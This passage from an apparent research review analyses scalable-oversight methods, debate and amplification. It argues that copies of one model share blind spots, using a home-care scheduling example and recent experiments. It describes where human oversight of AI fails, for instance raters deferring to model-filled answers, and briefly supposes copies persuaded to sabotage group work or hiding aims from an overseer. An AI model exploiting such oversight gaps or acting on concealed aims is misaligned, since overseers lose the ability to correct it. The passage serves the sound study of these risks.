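With a majority vote, safety also depends on the evidence being independent. The vote settles whether most of the evidence supports the claim, which is a different question from the original one. The two questions almost always have the same answer when the evidence is independent, but otherwise a flawless debate can answer the new question correctly and the original one incorrectly. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no number of extra questions to the judge can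 establish it; someone has to know how the evidence came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version and changes the definition of stability. The original definition limits Bob's error on each subclaim regardless of the answers to earlier subclaims, which leaves little room for errors to occur together. The revised definition limits only the overall chance of an error on each subclaim and allows errors to coincide in any pattern.

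This is more realistic for copies of one model, but it makes a majority vote look much less stable. Suppose all nine pieces of evidence are right, but Bob's estimates imply a 1% chance of error on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is about one in 80 million. In the worst case, errors always occur in groups of exactly five, and the majority is wrong 1.8% of the time. This gives ρ = 1.8, far above the original 1/2. ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion would change if all its evidence failed together, because one common cause could make that happen 1% of the time.

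The revised theorem allows a larger ρ, but the honest debater's guaranteed reward shrinks to 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument d levels deep. With ρ = 1.8 and five levels, Alice is guaranteed only 1/34 of the amount at stake in the last round, and training has to detect that small advantage. The theorem still assumes that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and that the judge is right about the last one, so the revision protects against coinciding errors in Bob's estimates but not against a blind spot in the argument itself.

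### A judge who is wrong about a few questions

Reliable human judgement is a large assumption. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as unlikely. Irving answered that debate is only a faster way to get the result of asking people about every branch of the argument, and that if their bias makes that result wrong, debate will be wrong too. As an example, he said people may be too willing to believe that a new safety scheme will work, which matters because AI companies plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research.

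Irving (2025) tries to deal with this by letting Bob overrule some human answers. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Questions are weighted by how often they come up, given by a probability distribution μ. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

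Suppose people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and Bob may mark up to that fraction and replace the answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size. An argument that relies on people's mistakes fails, because Bob can mark every mistake and supply the correct answer.

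How to choose the distribution μ is an unsolved problem. Suppose that ε is 1%, that people are often wrong about intimate care, and that the subject accounts for 0.5% of the questions people ordinarily face but 60% of those that trained debaters raise about home-care schedules. If μ describes ordinary questions, Bob can mark every question about intimate care. This defeats arguments that rely on people's mistakes about it, but it also prevents an honest Alice from winning any argument that needs a human answer on the subject. If μ describes the questions in trained debates, Bob can mark at most one in 60 of the questions about intimate care, which is too few to correct a systematic mistake.

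Developers can measure the distribution of questions that trained debaters raise by watching them debate, but they have no good reason to think that people seldom err on those questions, since debaters may steer towards ones that people get wrong. It is more plausible that people seldom err on ordinary questions, but nobody knows exactly how ordinary questions are distributed.

The marking rule would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts and asking him about each question. Cliff keeps no memory of earlier questions, and developers can test him on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't overrule people too often. Irving notes that Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance. Cliff also has Bob's blind spots, so the proposal helps most where the model's judgment is better than people's.

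### Why one theorem gives copies no value

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, reverses the usual assumptions by treating the judge as perfect and the debaters as limited by what they know.

Young represents each possible output as a vector, a list of numbers that describes its features. A model can produce outputs only in certain directions, which together form its subspace. The direction w represents what people want. An output of length 1 scores 1 if it points along w and 0 if it is at right angles to it. Young then derives the gain from debate in four steps.

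1. The best score that a model can reach alone is the length of w's projection, or shadow, on its subspace. Call this K for the better of the two models.
2. Young assumes that debate can produce any combination of the two models' directions. The best score in a debate is therefore the length of w's shadow on the combined subspace.
3. The combined subspace consists of the better model's own directions and any extra ones, at right angles to them, that only the other model supplies. Let h be the length of w's shadow on the extra directions. It measures the relevant knowledge that only the other model has.
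4. The two shadows are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the best score in a debate is √(K² + h²).

The gain from debate is therefore

√(K² + h²) − K

| Relevant knowledge that only the other model has (h) | Best score in a debate when K = 0.8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical models) | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.806 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.854 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

A small difference in knowledge adds very little, because the gain is roughly h² / 2K when h is small. Adding a third or fourth model works the same way, with K replaced by the score that the earlier models can reach together, so each new model with the same h adds less than the one before.

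Debate can't recover anything that neither model represents. Suppose that cost and punctuality account for 0.8 of w, and that only the second model represents matching carers to clients who speak their language, which accounts for 0.1. The remaining 0.59 is continuity of care, which neither model represents. (These are lengths at right angles, so their squares add up to 1.) Debate raises the score from 0.8 to 0.806, and a longer debate can't raise it further.

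Irving and colleagues treated shared weights as an easy way to make the debaters equally strong. Young replies that shared weights remove debate's advantage, because they make h zero. This is correct within Young's model, but that model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, since its judge scores every output correctly, even one that no person could assess. A single AI trained on perfect scores doesn't need a critic. But in the 2018 theory the judge is weak, and two identical debaters let it settle problems that it couldn't settle with only one. Kenton and colleagues also found a small benefit in their training run from a critic with the same weights as the generator, which should not happen if Young's result applied to real judges.

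The formula can also overstate the gain from debate between different models. Young assumes that debate combines the models' knowledge, but a zero-sum game rewards each debater when its own answer wins. In one of Young's examples, each model can score 0.71 alone, and the best combination scores 1. Neither model can produce that combination, so the judge would have to assemble it from their arguments. If the judge instead picks the better answer, the score stays at 0.71.

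Young proves that this kind of failure can occur, using a separate game in which each debater receives the score of the joint answer plus a bonus for arguing only for its own position. If cooperation would score 1 and playing safe would score 0.8, a bonus above 0.2 makes both debaters stop cooperating. The debaters in this game still share an interest in a good answer, which debaters in a zero-sum debate don't. Young therefore describes the formula as a ceiling on debate's value.

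The scoring is linear, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. In a schedule, more punctual visits elsewhere could compensate for a missed insulin visit. Young acknowledges that real standards often have thresholds and that the linear formula is easiest to defend for small changes to an answer that is already good.

Young's model also allows only one kind of blind spot, missing knowledge. Each debater makes perfect use of everything it represents and aims at exactly what people want, so it can't fail to notice something it knows or have a value error. Real debaters can do both. A language model that has read thousands of pages about dementia care surely represents continuity in some form, yet may not think of it while planning a schedule. A second model with the same knowledge would have an h close to zero, so Young's formula would give it almost no value. But if that second model mentioned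 the strangers, the judge would reject the schedule.

The restricted version of the 2018 formula can describe this case, because it depends on what a debater would actually say. With two copies, Alice's statements and Bob's objections come from the same set, S. If Bob is a different model, his objections come from another set, T. He exposes the problem with the nearest-carer schedule if T contains the objection about strangers, even if he knows nothing that Alice doesn't. But T may lack other objections that are in S. Suppose S contains a winning objection to 90 of 100 flawed schedules, and T to 80, including six of the ten that S misses. Replacing the copy with the new model would lower the number of flawed schedules that Bob can defeat from 90 to 80, while letting both models object would raise it to 96.

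## How an error shared by every subagent passes through amplification

In theory, amplification is as powerful as debate. Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can settle under perfect play, can be defined equivalently through games between opponents, like debate, or through questions that split repeatedly into smaller ones, like amplification. But the equivalence assumes that somebody splits every question well. In practice, copies of one model do most of the splitting, so a consideration they all leave out can be missing from every level.

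### The home-care schedule as a tree of questions

Suppose a manager at the home-care agency uses amplification to decide whether to adopt the nearest-carer schedule. The resulting tree of questions might resemble the transit example by Christiano and colleagues, in which one branch covers which groups of users a design serves badly and what matters most to each.

- Should the agency adopt the nearest-carer schedule?
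  - What will it cost?
    - How many hours will carers spend driving?
    - How much overtime will they work?
  - How often will carers be late?
    - Which rounds leave too little time between visits?
    - How bad is the morning traffic?
  - What problems will it cause for clients?
    - Which groups of clients might it serve badly?
    - What matters most to each group, and does the schedule provide it?

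The manager writes the questions about cost, lateness and problems for clients, and gives each to a copy of the model. Each copy then gets help from further copies. In the branch about clients, one copy answers that people in outlying villages might do badly because carers have a long drive to reach them. Another answers that these people care most about visits starting on time. The copy they are helping combines the two replies and reports that eleven visits may start late. The manager weighs this against the savings on driving and approves the schedule.

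### Three places where continuity can drop out

In this tree, nobody asks how many different carers a client will see. The way a question is split can cause such a gap. Suppose a copy divides the schedule by visit and asks 8,400 times whether a qualified carer will arrive. Every answer can correctly be yes even if a client sees many different carers, because that shows up only when someone looks at all of the client's visits together. The manager may notice a gap in their own three questions, but they don't see the questions copies ask lower down.

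A copy can give **a wrong answer at a leaf**, the lowest level of the tree. It might say that a client will see four carers a month when the schedule sends nineteen. The manager can catch this by picking one client and counting the names on their schedule. The 2018 experiments had a similar safeguard, since some questions at the bottom of each tree automatically received the correct answer. No such answer exists for "Which groups of clients might it serve badly?" If a copy leaves out people with dementia, the manager will notice only if they think of dementia themselves.

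Copies can share a wrong judgment about what is important enough to pass up the tree. A copy might learn that under a proposed schedule clients will see nineteen carers, and leave this out of its summary because it sees no problem, even though the manager would have rejected the schedule on seeing the number. The deeper in the tree the number first appears, the more copies have to pass it on. If five copies each kept it nine times in ten, independently, it would reach the manager 59% of the time, and running the tree again would often recover it. But if all five drop it for the same reason, it never reaches the manager. The manager can partly get around this by asking each copy to list what it considered and dismissed, though the replies will be longer.

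The manager sees very little of a large tree. If every question splits into three and the tree goes five levels down, it contains 364 questions, but the manager reads only three answers. Much of the tree may never be recorded. In the 2018 design, each round of training splits a question only one level, because X, the model in training, has already learned to answer the subquestions directly. Christiano and colleagues expect that X's reasoning will generally not follow the steps of the tree it learned from, so the manager can't inspect a branch to find what was left out.

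But a large tree gives the copies many chances to think of a consideration that any one of them would probably miss. If each of the 364 questions had an independent 1% chance of leading a copy to think of continuity, at least one copy would do so 97% of the time. If the copies above then saw why it mattered, they would pass it up the tree, and X would learn to mention it without the tree. Amplification can therefore repair a failure to notice, provided each copy has a large enough chance of thinking of the consideration. If that chance were one in a million per question, the same tree would produce it about 0.04% of the time.

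Amplification helps much less when the copies share a value error than when they tend to overlook the same flaw, because even if one copy raises the flaw, the copies above it will dismiss it as unimportant. Debate has roughly the opposite pattern, since the reward for winning may lead a debater to raise a flaw it would otherwise treat as unimportant, but not one it never identifies.

### What changes when the model takes over the splitting

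As training goes on, H′, the model that learns to predict the person's decisions, takes over from the manager. Suppose the manager asks about the number of carers in three out of ten recorded sessions. H′ will also ask three times in ten if it reproduces this habit exactly, but it will never ask if it always chooses the most likely question. Nothing in the training shows that the other seven sessions were worse. Christiano and colleagues explain that the method has no external measure of a good answer and relies entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the replies.

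X then learns only from the questions and final answers, and an answer approving the schedule looks the same whether or not anyone considered continuity. In later rounds, X may use what it learned from such approvals to answer part of a larger question, such as whether to extend the scheme to another town.

Random mistakes are easier to detect than shared ones. In one of the 2018 tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, because a correct answer needed several correct answers from the level below. Random mistakes also tend to make subanswers contradict one another, and the hand-written algorithm in those experiments returned a question mark when they did. A shared omission produces no contradiction, so the answers can look consistent from one round to the next.

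If training reached its ideal limit, the model would answer as an enormous team of people would, and only human blind spots would remain. But Hubinger points out that reaching that limit would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Hubinger also notes that the model can take the person's place part of the time, for instance more often when it is confident. This saves human labour but is a poor way to find shared blind spots. Copies that have never thought of continuity won't be unsure about it, so the person will see fewer of the questions where human judgment is most needed.

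*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports an experiment from October 2026 that used a similar rule. Its 416 raters judged questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive, with or without help. In one form of help, Google's Gemini split the task into subtasks and answered each several times. When enough of its answers to a subtask agreed, Gemini filled in that answer for the rater to accept or edit. The rater answered the remaining subtasks, and Gemini either split the unresolved ones further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. Gemini's confidence was the agreement among its answers, which can be high because they all contain the same mistake.

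With this help, the majority answer of three raters was right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so the share of all questions on which people could have corrected Gemini fell from about 13% to 8%. The raters also recognised only 84.9% of the detailed unsafe plans, down from 89.7%. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer.

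The researchers caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the difference. Gemini also had no web search while helping, although it did have search when working alone on two of the eight question sets. Even so, the result is worrying for amplification, because overall accuracy rose while people became less likely to correct the model's errors. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the splitting had worked.

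### Combining copies and simplifying questions

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2018 amplification paper, recognised early on that a large tree can multiply mistakes. If an answer depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being disastrous, the answer will be disastrous about 10% of the time. To counter this, he proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often. In one version, three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. If just one fails, the other two must be able to tell its proposal from a good one.

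Copies of one model can guard against each other's failures if those failures occur at random. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one day in a million he might feel an urge to destroy the world. Other copies of him could prevent the damage, since they probably wouldn't all feel that urge on the same day. But if a clever argument could convince him to sabotage the group's work, showing it to ten copies would convince all ten.

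A shared blind spot resembles the clever argument because the failure depends on the question, not on which copy answers it. Suppose each copy is wrong 90% of the time on questions about intimate care. Even if their errors on those questions are otherwise independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong 97% of the time, so voting makes the answers to these questions less reliable.

Christiano's proposal for failures that depend on the input is security amplification. The group breaks a long question into simple pieces, so that no copy reads anything complicated enough to contain a dangerous argument. He tentatively defines the complexity of a question Q as

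k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the chance that a particular random way of inventing questions would produce Q. Common questions therefore have low complexity. For example, "When did this happen?" can help to establish whether an event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu, so it comes up more often than either of those larger questions.

The argument needs a threshold, k⁰. Copies must be able to split every question above k⁰ into simpler ones, and every question below it must be safe. The group can then keep splitting until only safe questions remain. Each time whole groups become the units of a larger group, a successful attack should become harder to find. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He later concluded that his method of splitting questions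 couldn't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

Security amplification assumes that dangerous questions are rare and complicated, but a value error about continuity of care can affect short, ordinary ones. A copy with this error will give the wrong answer to "Does it matter if a different carer comes each day?" Further splitting may even remove the detail that the client has dementia, which would have made the right answer clearer. Christiano designed the proposal to resist attacks, so it's no surprise that it doesn't protect against an unintentional omission.

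### Whether good parts make a good whole

Wei Dai, who discussed these proposals with Christiano online, argued that splitting a task among copies can destroy knowledge. A person who has learned French from examples may be able to translate a whole sentence but not explain how. If each copy sees only a word or two, none of them can use that skill. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts this loss and says the system may eventually be able to offer only advice such as consulting a dictionary. He hopes it can recover what it needs from outside sources, including human experts.

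Dai suspected that understanding what people want is a skill of the same kind. A system that works only on small pieces might take requests too literally and have little sense of what its user would mind. An experienced care planner might look at a client's whole week and sense that something is wrong before being able to say what. Copies that each see only one visit can't form that impression.

Christiano replied that such mistakes would be failures of competence rather than intention. He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, and says such a system could still make mistakes that a thoughtful person wouldn't. He hopes that amplification will make the system better at understanding people while it continues to accept correction. This is a reasonable defence of his definition, but a system aligned in this sense could still have a shared blind spot and send strangers.

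Christiano also saw that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a bad result. In his example, a group first asks what the user wants, then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. For the home-care agency, the first answer might be low costs and punctual visits. The next copy would pursue exactly those goals, with no reason to ask whether the list was complete. In his discussion with Dai, Christiano recommended asking instead what to do given that the list is only a best guess. This gives the copies a reason to check with the manager or the clients before they act, and it seems an easy improvement to make.

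Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, raised a broader objection. He pictured a vast number of people who each work for one day and pass messages along without knowing what the whole system is doing. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who writes Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. In Yudkowsky's view, the workers may all be good people, but their goodness can't guide decisions that none of them understands.

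Christiano replied that he doesn't assume good parts will make a good whole. He thinks misalignment arises when a process in the system optimises for the wrong goal. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. This may answer the worry that a harmful goal could take over the group, but it doesn't deal with shared omissions, because hundreds of copies can overlook the same thing without pursuing a harmful goal.

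Yudkowsky also imagined a network that plays Go a little better if it runs for longer. Developers could train it to imitate its own longer runs, but without results from actual games, the only measure of its improvement would be its own evaluations. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers. For continuity of care, this is plausible if people do the thinking, but less reassuring if imperfect imitations replace them.

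Both men doubted that perfect imitation was practical. Christiano suggested that a smarter agent could oversee a weaker one to catch bad behaviour by an imperfect imitation, perhaps sharing weights with it to explain its reasoning. Sharing weights might help the overseer find a concealed aim, but it could also give the overseer the same blind spots as the weaker agent.

He wanted experiments to settle how far people can split up difficult work. A commenter who defended the approach expected good demonstrations within a year or two, but two years later admitted progress had been much slower than hoped.

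More recent work has made Yudkowsky's concern easier to test. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a powerful planner splits a task, a human-level AI solves and scores each part, and the planner assembles the result. The framework relies on part-to-complete generalisation, the assumption that good parts will lead the planner to build a good whole. The paper doesn't test this assumption, but it gives an example of how it could fail. An AI agent has to book one restaurant that suits a group of friends. It has working procedures for asking about preferences, finding a restaurant everyone likes and booking a table. If it books every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits them all, the friends end up with many unnecessary reservations.

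Mai and colleagues suggest allowing only simple ways of combining the parts, making the parts substantial enough that combining them needs little judgement, and having the human-level AI assess a summary of the whole. These measures could help with a wrong weighting but protect less against a missing subquestion, because the planner's reward is a score for the final result plus scores for the parts it chose to create. Leaving out continuity doesn't lower that reward unless the check on the final result covers it.

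### Training the questioner as an adversary

Plain amplification doesn't reward anyone for finding faults. Irving and colleagues suggest an adversarial questioner, which would earn a reward by helping the checker expose inconsistencies. This matters most when the useful questions are hard to find. An amplification tree that compares pairs needs about ten levels to choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, while a debater can defeat a bad choice in one move by naming a better one. An adversarial questioner could take a similar shortcut, and it wouldn't be limited to questions that a person would think of.

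Suppose the answerer reports that the schedule will cause no serious problems for clients. An adversarial questioner might ask how many carers a client with dementia will see in a month, and then what families usually say about frequent changes of staff. The answerer replies that the client will see nineteen carers and that families find the changes distressing. These answers conflict with the original report, so the questioner earns a reward when the checker notices. The questioner could do this even if it shared the answerer's value error, because it only has to predict what the checker will see as a contradiction. It could also catch a copy that had miscounted the carers or left the number out of its summary.

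If the questioner is another copy of the model, however, it may never ask about carers or families, and training can't reward a question that is never asked. An incomplete answer can also be consistent. If every reply concerns cost and punctuality, and all the figures agree, the questioner has no inconsistency to expose. Developers could also reward it for pointing out omissions, but it would still have to identify what was missing.

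The result also depends on the checker. A manager who reads that a client will see nineteen carers, and that families find this distressing, will probably reject the claim that there are no serious problems. If the checker is another copy with the same value error, it may judge the three answers consistent. The questioner then gets no reward for asking, and training will steer it towards questions about overtime.

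## What experiments with copies of one model have found

Researchers have tested copies of one model both in cooperative multi-agent debate, where the copies revise their answers towards agreement and then vote, and in adversarial debate before a judge.

Only the adversarial experiments test debate as a way of supervising AI. Cooperative experiments can show how often copies are wrong together and whether conversation helps, but not whether a reward for winning would lead a copy to object. They are a little closer to amplification, in which no copy is rewarded for contradicting another. But subagents in amplification usually answer different subquestions and don't argue about the answers, so the results apply to it only loosely.

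### When the copies try to agree

In 2024, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu described how cooperative debate can turn into an echo chamber, in which repetition amplifies an error that discussion should have corrected. An echo chamber can leave every copy wrong even if one was right at the start, whereas a shared blind spot leads copies to make the same error even when they don't communicate. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a comparison group of copies that reason for just as long but can't communicate.

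Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made this comparison with three small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each group had three copies of one model. The 2,400 questions were split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety. Each question had either a numerical answer or a fixed set of options. The copies first answered separately. In each of three further rounds, every copy read all three copies' latest responses, including its own, and answered again. In the comparison condition, called reflection, each copy went through the same rounds but saw only its own responses.

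Batra and colleagues measured wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer. Talking raised it by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. For Qwen and Llama, they also give the rates by subject:

| Questions with a reference answer | Qwen, reflection | Qwen, debate | Llama, reflection | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.6% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% |
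| Knowledge and reasoning | 6.7% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% |
| Safety | 6.9% | 10.1% | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| Values and moral judgement | 6.1% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12.8% |

The increases are evidence of an echo chamber. The reflection columns are more informative about shared blind spots, because those copies never communicated and their rates are already about two thirds of the rates after debate. Independent mistakes would not produce so much agreement. Before any discussion, the majority of the Qwen copies was right on 88% of questions. If the copies made mistakes independently, that majority accuracy would mean each copy was wrong about 22% of the time, and all three were wrong together on only about 1% of questions. The rate under reflection was more than six times as high.

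The 6.6% figure is not an estimate of b, the share of flaws that no copy would ever raise. Some questions are hard for a model of this size, and a few reference answers may be mistaken. Three copies are also too few to rule out chance, and a copy that gives a wrong answer might still identify the error if asked to criticise that answer.

Compared with a vote on the copies' first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. But the groups lost the disagreement that might have warned somebody of a mistake. After debate, the Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions, and they were unanimous in about nine out of ten of those cases.

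The effective number of independent opinions follows a similar pattern. On questions with a reference answer, three copies were equivalent to 1.07 independent opinions after three rounds of debate, for every model, and to between 1.27 and 1.62 under reflection. So these groups had lost most of their independence before they exchanged any messages, though part of that loss comes from questions that are easy or hard for every copy. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, they were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 opinions after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection.

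A copy that disagreed with the other two usually gave in. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 76% of the time for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. For Qwen and Gemma, the proportion was about the same whether the group's final answer was right or wrong. Llama did somewhat better, with the lone copy's answer prevailing in 36% of the groups that were right in the end, compared with 20% of those that were wrong.

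Batra and colleagues also made copies answer immediately after reading the other responses, before writing any reasoning of their own. When a Qwen copy changed its answer during debate, it already gave the new answer at this point 65% of the time. Under reflection, the figure was 22%. The reasoning in a message influenced the copies more than the bare answer did, so they weren't merely repeating a popular answer. But a copy had often adopted its new answer before it wrote its explanation, so the explanation didn't count as a separate check. A person who reads three such explanations may think that three copies worked through the problem, when two of them accepted the third's argument and then wrote their own versions of it.

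### Larger groups and different roles

Larger groups have more chances to include a copy with the right answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, and on a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions they call MMLU-Hard. In the debate condition, each copy revised its answer twice, each time after reading shortened responses from the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each copy also revised its answer twice, but without seeing the other copies' responses. In a third condition, each copy read other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems.

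Debate was less accurate than self-correction for all three models on both tests, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The gap was usually small, but on GSM-Hard Ministral scored 20.7% with debate and 48.3% with self-correction, because copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others. Qwen did best on GSM-Hard when its copies read about unrelated problems, which suggests that the content of the other copies' arguments did not help there. Five of the six comparisons used only 100 problems, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

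Bertalanič and Fortuna also recorded how often at least one of the ten copies had the right answer, even if the group voted for another. Their figures divide the problems into three groups:

| Test and model | Group right after debate | Group wrong, but at least one copy right | No copy right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8% | 5.7% | 35.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7% | 32.3% | 47.0% |
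| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3% | 9.3% | 51.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7% | 13.7% | 25.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0% | 24.3% | 30.7% |

A vote gets every problem in the middle column wrong, but a debate before a judge might get some of them right, because one copy with the right answer may be enough to persuade the judge. The middle column contains between a third and a half of the groups' errors on MMLU-Hard.

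The last column is more worrying for debate because it shows where all ten copies of the model failed together. It is a rough guide to shared blind spots at best. The figures come from the end of the discussion, so they may overstate shared blind spots if conformity removed right answers that some copies held at first. They may understate them on multiple-choice questions, where one of the ten copies may have chosen the right option by luck. Failing to solve a difficult problem is also different from overlooking something obvious, such as a stranger arriving to wash a client with dementia.

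*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 13 existing datasets, some with images. By default, all participants in a discussion are copies of the same model. Li and colleagues examined by hand a random sample of 100 cases in which the group's answer was wrong. In 65, the copies had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, which Li and colleagues call collective delusion. In 17, the right answer had come up during the discussion, but the procedure for choosing the final answer did not select it. In the other 18, either a correct copy gave way to a wrong consensus or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or broken formatting.

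The 65% figure covers only failures, so it doesn't mean that copies mislead one another in 65% of discussions. The category includes both echo chambers and errors that every copy made from the start. Still, the figure suggests that a better way of choosing among the copies' answers would have corrected only a minority of these failures.

Some groups in *M3MAD-Bench* used an adversarial format, in which one copy had to argue against another. On the text datasets, this did worse than a single answer from the same model for all five models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 51.0% to 38.2%, while a simple cooperative debate raised it to 53.9%. Accuracy fell much less for the more capable Qwen2.5-14B, from 65.3% to 63.6%. These results are only weak evidence against debate as a training method, because Li and colleagues didn't train the copies to find real flaws. They only instructed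 the copies to disagree, which produces objections even when there are no flaws.

Developers can also give each copy a different job. Ji (2026, *More Debate, Same Evidence*) used panels of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, a much more capable model than those in the other cooperative experiments. Each panel decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. The copies judged separately, read one another's arguments and then judged again.

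The roles created less variety than their names suggest. Across six benchmarks with 1,950 examples, the error correlation between the advocate and the domain expert was 0.86. The skeptic was more independent. Its error correlation with the advocate was 0.52 overall, but ranged from 0.29 on one benchmark to 0.98 on another. The average correlation across the three pairs makes a panel worth about 1.3 independent opinions. When the skeptic disagreed, it usually didn't change the result, because the rules let any two copies outvote it.

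The second round also added very little new. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything said in the first round, and the typical distance was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no difference. Ji then automatically rewrote the roles' instructions and compared the original panel with seven rewritten versions on 120 new examples. The best version was right on 59% of them and the original on 53%. All eight versions were wrong on the same 49 examples, and in 40 of these the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported, according to the answer key.

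Random oversights would not fall so heavily on one side. Every copy had the evidence, so the copies may have shared too strict a standard for what counts as support. If so, they noticed the relevant facts but gave them the wrong weight. Changing the instructions did little to correct this. Ji's comparison with a single judge is less informative, because that judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. The panels did between 4.4 points worse and 8.5 points better than that judge, depending on the benchmark, and nobody can tell how much of the difference came from debate.

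### When one copy tries to win

In adversarial experiments, one copy can gain by exposing the other's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories against a copy of itself. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. When the researchers instead trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent, becoming more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

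This result was important because earlier attempts to train debaters had not clearly helped judges. But the researchers assigned one copy to argue for the right answer and the other to argue for a plausible wrong one. Both copies might overlook a key passage, but they could never both argue for the same wrong answer, which is the main way a shared blind spot would cause harm.

Elasky and colleagues removed this safeguard in their experiments with programming and logic problems by letting the critic agree with the proposer, so a wrong solution could go unopposed. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the two debaters as copies of the stronger model. The strongest debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5, and copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

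In the three pairings where debate helped, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over hearing the proposer alone, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. For one pairing, the gain fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In one example, a critic caught a mistake made by another copy of the same model. The task was to write a program that decides whether a tree with n nodes can have subtree sizes that add up to a given number, s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected s only if it was below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5. The judge checked this and changed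 its verdict.

The critic could do this because checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Across the five pairings, the debaters solved between 60% and 74% of problems on their own, but correctly judged between 76% and 91% of solutions. A model acting as critic can therefore spot many of the mistakes it makes as a proposer. This is the best experimental evidence against the view that copies can't help each other.

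Many mistakes remained, however. When critics went wrong, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions, especially on the logic puzzles, and seldom invented objections to right ones. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. A judge that relies this closely on a critic will probably miss most of what the critic misses, so improving the judge may help little unless the critic improves too.

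Other failures were not caused by blind spots. In one debate between copies of gpt-oss-120B, the critic correctly said that the proposer's program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge approved the program anyway, wrongly stating that it had a special rule for this case. A critic with different blind spots would not have helped, because this one had already found the error. Judges in that pairing checked the solution for themselves in 82% of their correct verdicts when they heard only the proposer, but in 31% when there was also a critic.

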